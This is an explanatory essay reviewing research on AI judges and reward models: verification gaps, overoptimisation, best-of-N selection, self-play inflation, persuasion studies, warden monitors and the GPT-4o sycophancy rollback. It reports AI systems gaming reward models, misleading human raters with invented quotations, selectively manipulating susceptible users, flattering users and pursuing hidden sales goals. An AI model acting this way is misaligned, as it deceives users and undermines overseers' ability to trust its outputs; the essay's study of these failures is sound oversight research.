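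To study the factual kind, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali curing a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated material, the models lost the ability to produce the facts before the ability to recognise them. However, when the researchers changed an answer in the training data, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one.

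Commercial models show a similar pattern on real facts. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When Davidson and colleagues proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model will accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time.

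That is a large advantage, but it depends on someone proposing the right score. If the model also had to judge twenty wrong scores, the same error rate would lead it to accept two or three of them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's group found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognized them. This is hard to reconcile with the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy of only 41%. A simpler explanation may be that Song's models judged their own guesses. A model usually finds its own wrong guesses plausible, whereas a correct answer from someone else gives it new information.

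Language models' advantage at judging over producing is more dependable on tasks that depend on computation than on tasks that depend on knowledge. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judging helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with science and general knowledge. Checking an answer about science or general knowledge takes much the same knowledge as finding it.

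Nobody can measure the gap between judging and producing aesthetic work in the same way, because there is no answer key. The evidence is therefore most limited for the fuzzy tasks that make alignment research hard to judge.

### Models that check their own work

An overseer with the same abilities as the policy needs judging to add something that producing missed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues looked for this by having Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, answer each question 100 times. They then compared ways of choosing an answer on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

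| How the final answer is chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the first answer | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama checks its own answers | 78.1% | 43.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of 33 judges | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Perfect judge | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Llama's results barely improved when it checked its own answers. The last row overstates Llama's ability, particularly on GPQA, because a hundred attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess.

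Newer models that reason at length before answering also gain little from judging their own finished answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the models are already using their advantage in judging to produce better answers, which leaves less for a separate judge of equal ability to improve. Similarly, when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gain from judging disappeared within two or three rounds.

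Models are more useful for judging answers from other model families than from their own. Lu and colleagues found that a judge accepts more wrong answers from models whose solutions are more like its own.

Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon's group, partly overcomes this by combining many judges and giving more weight to the reliable ones. It estimates reliability mostly from how often the judges agree, since judges with unrelated errors agree more than chance would predict only to the extent that they can tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. If it accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies them by only 1.2. A simple average gives both judges the same weight, which helps explain why averaging ten reward models did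 worse than taking the first answer.

The method assumes that judges make independent mistakes, but their mistakes are not entirely independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less than the one before, partly because the judges shared biases on hard questions.

### What a good judge now costs

Those who expect judgement to carry over well had argued that reward models are small and that developers put little effort into them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found some support for the point about size. They trained a judge with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver, and it kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using 99.97% less computation. But they trained it on the scores of 33 other models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and tested it on questions from the same benchmark. The result shows that a small model can learn a narrow skill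 at judging once larger models have provided the scores.

The claim about effort is out of date. Where a program can't check the answer, developers now use learned reward models, written grading criteria (rubrics) and language-model judges, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Some judges reason before they give a score, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares these with judges that give only a verdict.

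Researchers also build tests just for judges. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, covers separate benchmarks for mathematics, resistance to stylistic tricks and the ability to write critiques. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, most of which contain one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. A high score helps predict how well a reward model will pick the best of several finished answers. When a policy trains against the reward model, a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good results, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025).

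DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went furthest in treating judging as a skill to train. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check. They found no useful evaluation advantage to start from, because existing models often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws. So they built one:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a judge to list a proof's flaws and predict the score, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.
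2. The judge could earn full reward by guessing the score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real, and used its verdicts to train the first.
3. They trained a model to write proofs that the judge scored highly. As the proofs improved and their errors became subtler, the researchers ran the judge many times on each new proof, used the second judge to confirm any flaws, and trained the judge on the results.

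In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and its scores agreed well with experts' in spot checks. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition on which the best human scored 90. Mathematicians graded its proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the AI judge's scores.

In each round, the model that wrote proofs started as a copy of the judge, so the two were the same size. Running the judge also took a lot of compute. In the most intensive searches, a proof had to pass 64 separate checks. If each check has an independent 5% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of the 64 will catch it about 96% of the time, but they will all miss it if the judge can't detect that kind of flaw.

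### Judges that stand still and judges that improve

As a model gets stronger, the same judge catches a smaller share of its errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make careless slips, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the drop, since a strong model is more likely to be right when the key is wrong, but the same trend appeared across subjects and for nearly every judge.

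Using a bigger model as the judge only partly helps. Zhou and colleagues found that judges generally improved as they got better at solving problems themselves. On hard mathematics, however, their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard verbal reasoning problems they did worse than guessing. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which removes most of the benefit of judging. On the hard problems, this approach went wrong in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly attributes the disappointing results of guided search on harder and less familiar problems to faulty judges.

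These experiments used older models, and today's judges would presumably do better on the same problems. But today's policies also make subtler mistakes, so it's unclear whether judges or policies are improving faster. Judging has the largest advantage over producing when a capable judge can follow a definite procedure or recognise a fact that someone else has supplied. The advantage is small when a model reviews its own finished work, and on some hard problems judging doesn't help at all.

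DeepSeek's experience suggests that, at least in competition mathematics, developers can restore the advantage of judging over producing where it is missing, and maintain it as the model writing the proofs improves. This worked because mathematicians can agree on which proofs are valid, so the first judge could learn from reliable judgments. On a task where experts disagree, the same procedure would start by training a judge on their conflicting judgments.

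## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its judge

A judge that scores ordinary answers accurately can misjudge the answers that training produces. Suppose a reward model gives long answers slightly higher scores. At first this does little harm, because longer answers often contain more useful content. But training favours whatever raises the score, and at some point padding becomes easier to add than content. The judge's accuracy on early answers is then a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones. When the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, this is called overoptimisation. It is one form of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

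### Picking the best of N answers

The simplest kind of optimisation needs no training. A model writes N answers, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what this "best-of-N" selection achieves in an idealised case. Let G be an answer's true quality and P the judge's score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If G and P follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), then

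G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is noise that has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the answer with the highest P leaves Z at zero on average, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is

ρ × (the expected highest score among N answers).

A perfect judge has a ρ of 1, so an imperfect judge delivers a fraction ρ of the perfect judge's gain. Among 100 answers, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.5, the chosen answer's true quality is on average only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the judge overrates it by the other 1.25. Both the gain and the overrating grow with the number of answers. To match a perfect judge picking from 16 answers, a judge with a ρ of 0.5 would have to pick from a little under 3,000.

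In this model, a mediocre judge slows progress but never reverses it. This holds only if the answers are independent draws from one distribution and the relationship between score and quality stays the same at the extremes. Real judges often violate the second condition. Reddy and Karmakar had a judge score short programs by their surface features, and measured true quality by running the programs. The selected program's quality peaked at around 500 candidates. By 2,048 candidates it had fallen to 0.10, barely above the 0.08 for a program picked at random, while selecting by running the programs reached 0.83.

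In a larger version of the test, a judge whose scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with quality reached only 32% of the quality that a perfect judge would have reached with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only about 0.12, but they reached 74% of a perfect judge's result with 32 candidates because they were good at ranking the top answers. So a judge's correlation with quality on ordinary outputs can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate how well it will select the best ones.

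### When a few errors are enormous

The size of the judge's rarest errors can matter more than its average accuracy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the judge's score as true quality plus an error, and compares two kinds of error. Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, become rare very quickly as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly, so a few can be extremely large, just as a few people are thousands of times richer than the average.

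If the judge's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, an answer with an extremely high score is probably better than average, and harder optimisation keeps improving the policy. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is usually the result of a huge error, and the answer is no better than average. Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

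The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't prevent this. Suppose the judge overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points. Its divergence from the starting policy is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.08,

so with η = 1 the penalty costs it only 0.08 points. The policy has gained a great deal of reward without becoming any more useful.

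Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. Developers can also rule out unlimited rewards by capping the score. But the theory's reassuring result assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

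Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

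The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N selection, it closely followed

true gain = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. The number α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the judge's errors catch up. The peak comes at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, that is d = 2.5, or selection from about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

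Bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because quality never declines under the simple model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving towards answers unlike any the small model was trained on.

Some of Gao and colleagues' results support the view that judges can keep up. Bigger reward models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation, and more training data also helped. A policy with six billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also calculated that retraining the judge on fresh labels k times during a run should add β × d × log k to the final gain, if α and β stay constant. However, they tried only two sizes of policy and warned that these trends might not hold once a policy was capable enough to manipulate its judge deliberately.

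Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of human judgement limits the gain. Leaving aside a factor for how many comparisons are relevant to a given prompt, their limit is roughly

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K the divergence the developers allow and M the number of comparisons behind the reward model. When data is the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%. Each extra unit of useful divergence calls for about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

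They proved this for an idealised case with normally distributed quality, then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely. Anyone who hopes to keep a judge ahead by collecting more ratings of the same kind would therefore need a lot more data for a small improvement. Even this may be optimistic, because both experiments treat the gold model's verdict as the truth and so leave out human mistakes.

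### Answers that mislead human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models of the time, with seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the human evaluators checked code.

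Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
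| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards, they were consistent and included invented quotations or statistics that people found convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and the programs often passed them all. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for true correctness instead, it improved and its mistakes misled people far less.

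*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive their raters. The software had cut the passages so short that, for about 87% of the questions, the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. As a result, both models had little to go on except how persuasive an argument sounded.

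Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but the reward hacking didn't return. They found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

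Wen, the paper's first author, has said that the study limited the judges' information by design, since human judges often lack the full context in practice. That is true of some oversight, but the published paper didn't mention this reason. The results with human judges still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to please an uninformed judge, but they are weak evidence about judges who have the information they need to tell right answers from wrong ones.

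### A model that trains on its own verdicts

Sometimes the model that writes the answers also judges them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies what happens when such a model trains on its own judgements, a method known as self-play.

1. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, writes four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions. The required format suppresses step-by-step reasoning, which keeps its accuracy low.
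2. The same model judges each answer without seeing the answer key.
3. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The cycle then runs once more.

Zhou checked the results against an answer key on 1,319 new questions. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

A short derivation shows where the gap comes from. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FP the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a × (1 − FN) right answers and (1 − a) × FP wrong ones. Subtracting a from the total gives

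gap = (1 − a) × FP − a × FN.

With the judge's error rates from one of Zhou's three runs, a thousand answers would divide up like this:

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 209 | 202 |
| Right answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| All answers accepted | 716 | 918 |
| Accepted minus right | 507 | 716 |

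In the last column, a is 0.202, FP is 0.906 and FN is 0.035, so the gap is 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716. The average over the three runs was slightly larger, at 0.735. Nearly all the change in the gap comes from the higher false-positive rate. The policy made about as many mistakes as before, but the new mistakes were tidier and the judge accepted more of them.

The formula also caps the gap at 1 − a, so the gap must be small when a policy is usually right. When Zhou let the model reason, it got 84% of its answers right, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09. The gap can be larger on tasks at the edge of a policy's ability, which are also the tasks where people most want a judge they can trust.

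Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before any training, so the experiment shows a weak judge getting worse, which is less alarming than a good judge going bad. When Zhou repeated the procedure with Google's Gemma 3 as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

A bigger or different judge should, on the face of it, catch mistakes that the policy had tailored to its own judgement. Zhou had other models score the same answers:

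| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy had never trained against most of these judges, yet all of them accepted more of its mistakes. The unanimous panel did best but still accepted more than half of them. If its members' errors had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted about 497 of the wrong answers, but they accepted 581. Weaver, which combines 33 judges, relies on their errors being mostly unrelated, but training a policy for approval appears to make it exploit the errors they share.

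Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou did find a remedy, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This cut the false-positive rate to 0.012, compared with 0.719 when the judge was told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful. The model and the question were the same, and the judge could see the policy's answer both times. Apparently, a judge that considers a proposed answer first tends to find reasons to accept it.

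A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07 here. In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and Zhou used the comparison between the two answers as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

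This protection gives up much of the evaluation advantage, because the judge has to produce an answer first. The judge could do so only because Zhou had handicapped the policy. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it could reason. A developer with such a judge could use the judge's answers directly.

Making the judge commit to its own solution first works less well on harder problems. Zhou had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. When the program it rated highest was chosen for each problem, there was a gap of 0.588 between its approval rate and the rate at which the chosen programs worked. Making it commit to its own solution before judging widened the gap to 0.637, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For a judge with eight billion parameters, the same step narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. The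 method also needs a final answer to compare, which essays and plans don't have.

Developers can also keep updating the judge during training, but this requires a source of truth outside the judge. Reddy and Karmakar trained a policy to write programs that a fixed reward model scored highly, and the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with real results for 10% of the programs, the policy ended up with six times as much real reward. DeepSeek's judge of mathematical proofs also improved during training, because researchers kept retraining it on newly confirmed flaws.

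### Persuading the judge

People who judge an essay or a plan often rely on the AI's own explanation of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can argue. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

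The AIs moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

Making more claims seems to explain much of the advantage. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. A rater who reacts this way would reward a policy for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

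An AI also persuaded people to give more to charity, raising the share of a £1 bonus they donated by 21 percentage points, compared with 7 for professional canvassers. The changes in opinion mostly faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This makes AI persuasion somewhat less worrying for democracy, but it doesn't help with training, which uses the rating a person gives at the time. However, Hackenburg and colleagues told their AIs to persuade, and the listeners had no particular reason to check the AIs' claims. A paid rater with time to look things up might be much harder to sway.

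AI persuasion is much weaker when the chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a simple vote for or against a monthly payment, that is 1 percentage point compared with 21.

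Part of the reason is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that touched on the policy. But even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument. A judge's situation is closer to hearing a sustained argument, because judges often have to read the AI's case for its own work.

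A model can learn to manipulate people without being told to if manipulation earns better feedback. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on its customers' thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

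Such behaviour is easy to miss. A developer who reads 30 conversations at random has a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and average satisfaction would look excellent. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. But Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of the evidence about paid raters, accept that training on users' feedback has already led released products to mislead people. Unlike a paid rater, who can follow instructions and check facts, a user mostly reports being pleased.

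### A warning from a second model

If people are poor at noticing manipulation, another AI could watch for it. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who talked to an AI adviser before making decisions such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. A second model, the warden, read the conversation and could warn the person privately but couldn't block anything.

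Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser but could still detect its manipulation, so this is an example of judging being easier than producing. Like Leike's bug-finder, the warden pointed out a problem and left the decision to the person. Debate extends this approach by having a second AI argue the opposite case.

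When the adviser was honest, people with a warden followed good advice 8.6 percentage points less often, partly because the warden flagged ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses as steering. The warden also helped least with hiring, where the drop in manipulation was not statistically significant. Wachowiak and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as the adviser and instructed it to pursue its hidden goal, but they did not train it against the warden. The 30.4% is therefore the success rate of a manipulator that had no chance to learn which tricks the warden misses.

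## Judging actions before their consequences arrive

The mathematics answers in Zhou's self-play experiments were already right or wrong when the judge scored them. The quality of advice about a career or a medical treatment depends mainly on what happens later, but RLHF usually requires a score straight away.

Judging an action in advance is a different job from judging an outcome. Anyone can say whether their holiday went well. To judge the itinerary beforehand, they would have to predict missed trains and bad weather. A judge who scores action a before its results arrive is estimating

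the sum over possible outcomes o of P(o | a) × V(o),

where V(o) is how good an outcome is and P(o | a) is the chance that the action leads to it. People's skill at recognising good and bad outcomes only supplies V. The chances need a forecast, and forecasting is a large part of what makes someone good at planning.

Judging a plan before its consequences arrive is still somewhat easier than producing it, because a planner may have to compare a thousand plans while the judge forecasts the results of one. But if the planner forecasts much better than the judge, the judge may reject the planner's best plans and accept bad ones that start well.

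### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Suppose 100 customers each want a television with 8K resolution, and an online shop has a suitable one for 60 of them. A truthful chatbot sells to those 60 and tells the other 40 that it has nothing for them. A chatbot that aims to please tells all 100 that they have found the right television, and 40 of them buy one that isn't 8K. Customers rate the chat 4 out of 5 if they think they got what they wanted, 2 if they leave with nothing, and 1 once they discover that the chatbot misled them. If a suitable television counts as +1, no purchase as 0 and an unsuitable television as −1, the results are:

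| | Truthful chatbot | Pleasing chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating straight after the chat | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Average rating after delivery | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Average benefit to the customer | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Training on the first row would teach the chatbot to lie, because the customers, though good judges of televisions, give their ratings too early.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *RLHS*. They trained small Llama models as chatbots to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses, while a larger Llama model played the customer and rated the service. When the simulated customer rated the service straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the real benefit to the customer fell, eventually becoming negative in the shopping task. The chatbots had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

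The remedy they proposed is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The simulated customer makes a decision, learns how it turned out, and only then gives a rating. With this change, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two shopping chatbots, which differed in the kind of rating used to train them:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
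| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one of them left its customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when the chatbot has information that the rater lacks. It is weaker evidence about distant consequences, because whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled during the chat, and the simulator only had to look it up in a product list.

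### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

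OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that immediate ratings can mislead a developer, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because OpenAI made several changes at once. The company recognised the problem after about two days of use, well before anyone could know how the advice had worked out, so some of the flaw was visible in the conversations themselves. The expert testers had partly noticed it.

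Slower harms would be harder to catch. In *Position*, a paper on language models and well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that single-session tests miss growing dependence and hardening beliefs, which can build up over weeks of conversations that each seem harmless. They want AI companies to offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their own goals. They haven't built one, and they acknowledge that these outcomes are hard to observe and to turn into a frequent training signal.

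### Pursuing what can be measured soon

Christiano expects the same problem to spread far beyond chatbots. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can try many messages on voters like Bob and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for finding out whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, because police can lower the reported figure by suppressing complaints.

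Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal that someone can measure quickly. He thinks people will correct the worst distortions for a while by improving the measures. Eventually the system will become too complex for them to do this unaided, and the AI that takes over the job will also pursue something easy to measure. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

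Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubted that this slow drift would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would lose control almost completely. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes what failure might look like rather than what he thinks is most likely.

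The comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* also include a dispute about whether AI systems would pursue the goals that developers measure. Christiano replied that this matters less than it seems, because organisations that pursue easily measured goals tend to outcompete others. That seems plausible where customers are slow to notice harm, but less so where they can quickly switch to a competitor.

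Short-term scores can mislead even when the final goal is a number. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had models run the buying desk of a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. In many runs, a restaurant that received less than it had ordered ordered less in later weeks, so saving money on stock could lose the business a customer. When the researchers optimised a model for daily scores on restocking single items, those scores rose but profit over the 90 days fell.

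Only three of the 16 leading models tested made more money on average than a fixed buying rule. In 323 runs where short deliveries reduced later orders, the models wrote down the connection 21% of the time. They both wrote it down and protected every customer from further shortages within three days in only 4% of the runs. These models often recognised a mistake and kept making it, which is a problem for the hope that an AI's own good judgement will keep it aligned.

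### Waiting for results

Developers could wait and score what happened. This fully preserves the evaluation advantage, because the judge only has to recognise a good outcome, but it is slower and sometimes less safe.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike discusses a hard case in which an AI predicts biological processes extremely well but can't explain its predictions, and uses them to design a drug. People can't tell whether the drug is safe without a trial, and the trial would miss very slow side effects. If the damage takes 15 years to appear, a three-year trial won't detect it, and a developer who waits for the full results will get two rounds of feedback in 30 years.

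Leike accepts that AI-assisted judging wouldn't work well here unless developers had enough safety margin to train on real outcomes, meaning that patients could survive the AI's mistakes. He expects his automated alignment researcher to manage without such long-term feedback. That expectation is reasonable for a bug report, but less so for a proposal for training the next generation of AI, whose flaws might appear only after people had come to depend on it.

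Late results are also hard to learn from. *RELACE* (2026) notes that when AI agents browse the web or do simulated housework, a reward at the end of a long task obscures how much each action contributed. In ordinary life, many other events affect the result. Suppose one chatbot's advice leaves people a tenth of a standard deviation better off after a year than another's. A developer would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the chatbots' immediate ratings differed by half a standard deviation, about 63 people per group would be enough.

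Advertisers have this problem constantly, because a customer may buy something long after clicking on an advertisement. *DMRL* (2026) describes one solution, which is to predict long-term results from early signals. This gives faster feedback, but it puts a forecast back into the score, and a policy trained on that score may learn to exploit the forecast's errors.

### Simulating the results

RLHS avoids waiting for an action's consequences by simulating them. The rater still judges an outcome, so the evaluation advantage remains, but the simulator now has to forecast that outcome.

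Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be perfect. If it has no access to the conversation, the chatbot can't influence its forecast by raising false hopes, and so gains nothing from raising them. This is a good argument against training on flattery, but it offers less protection against a policy that finds actions whose results the simulator overrates. A simulator that didn't model slow liver damage would approve Leike's drug even if the AI was completely honest about it. Developers also give up any useful strategy whose benefits the simulator can't represent.

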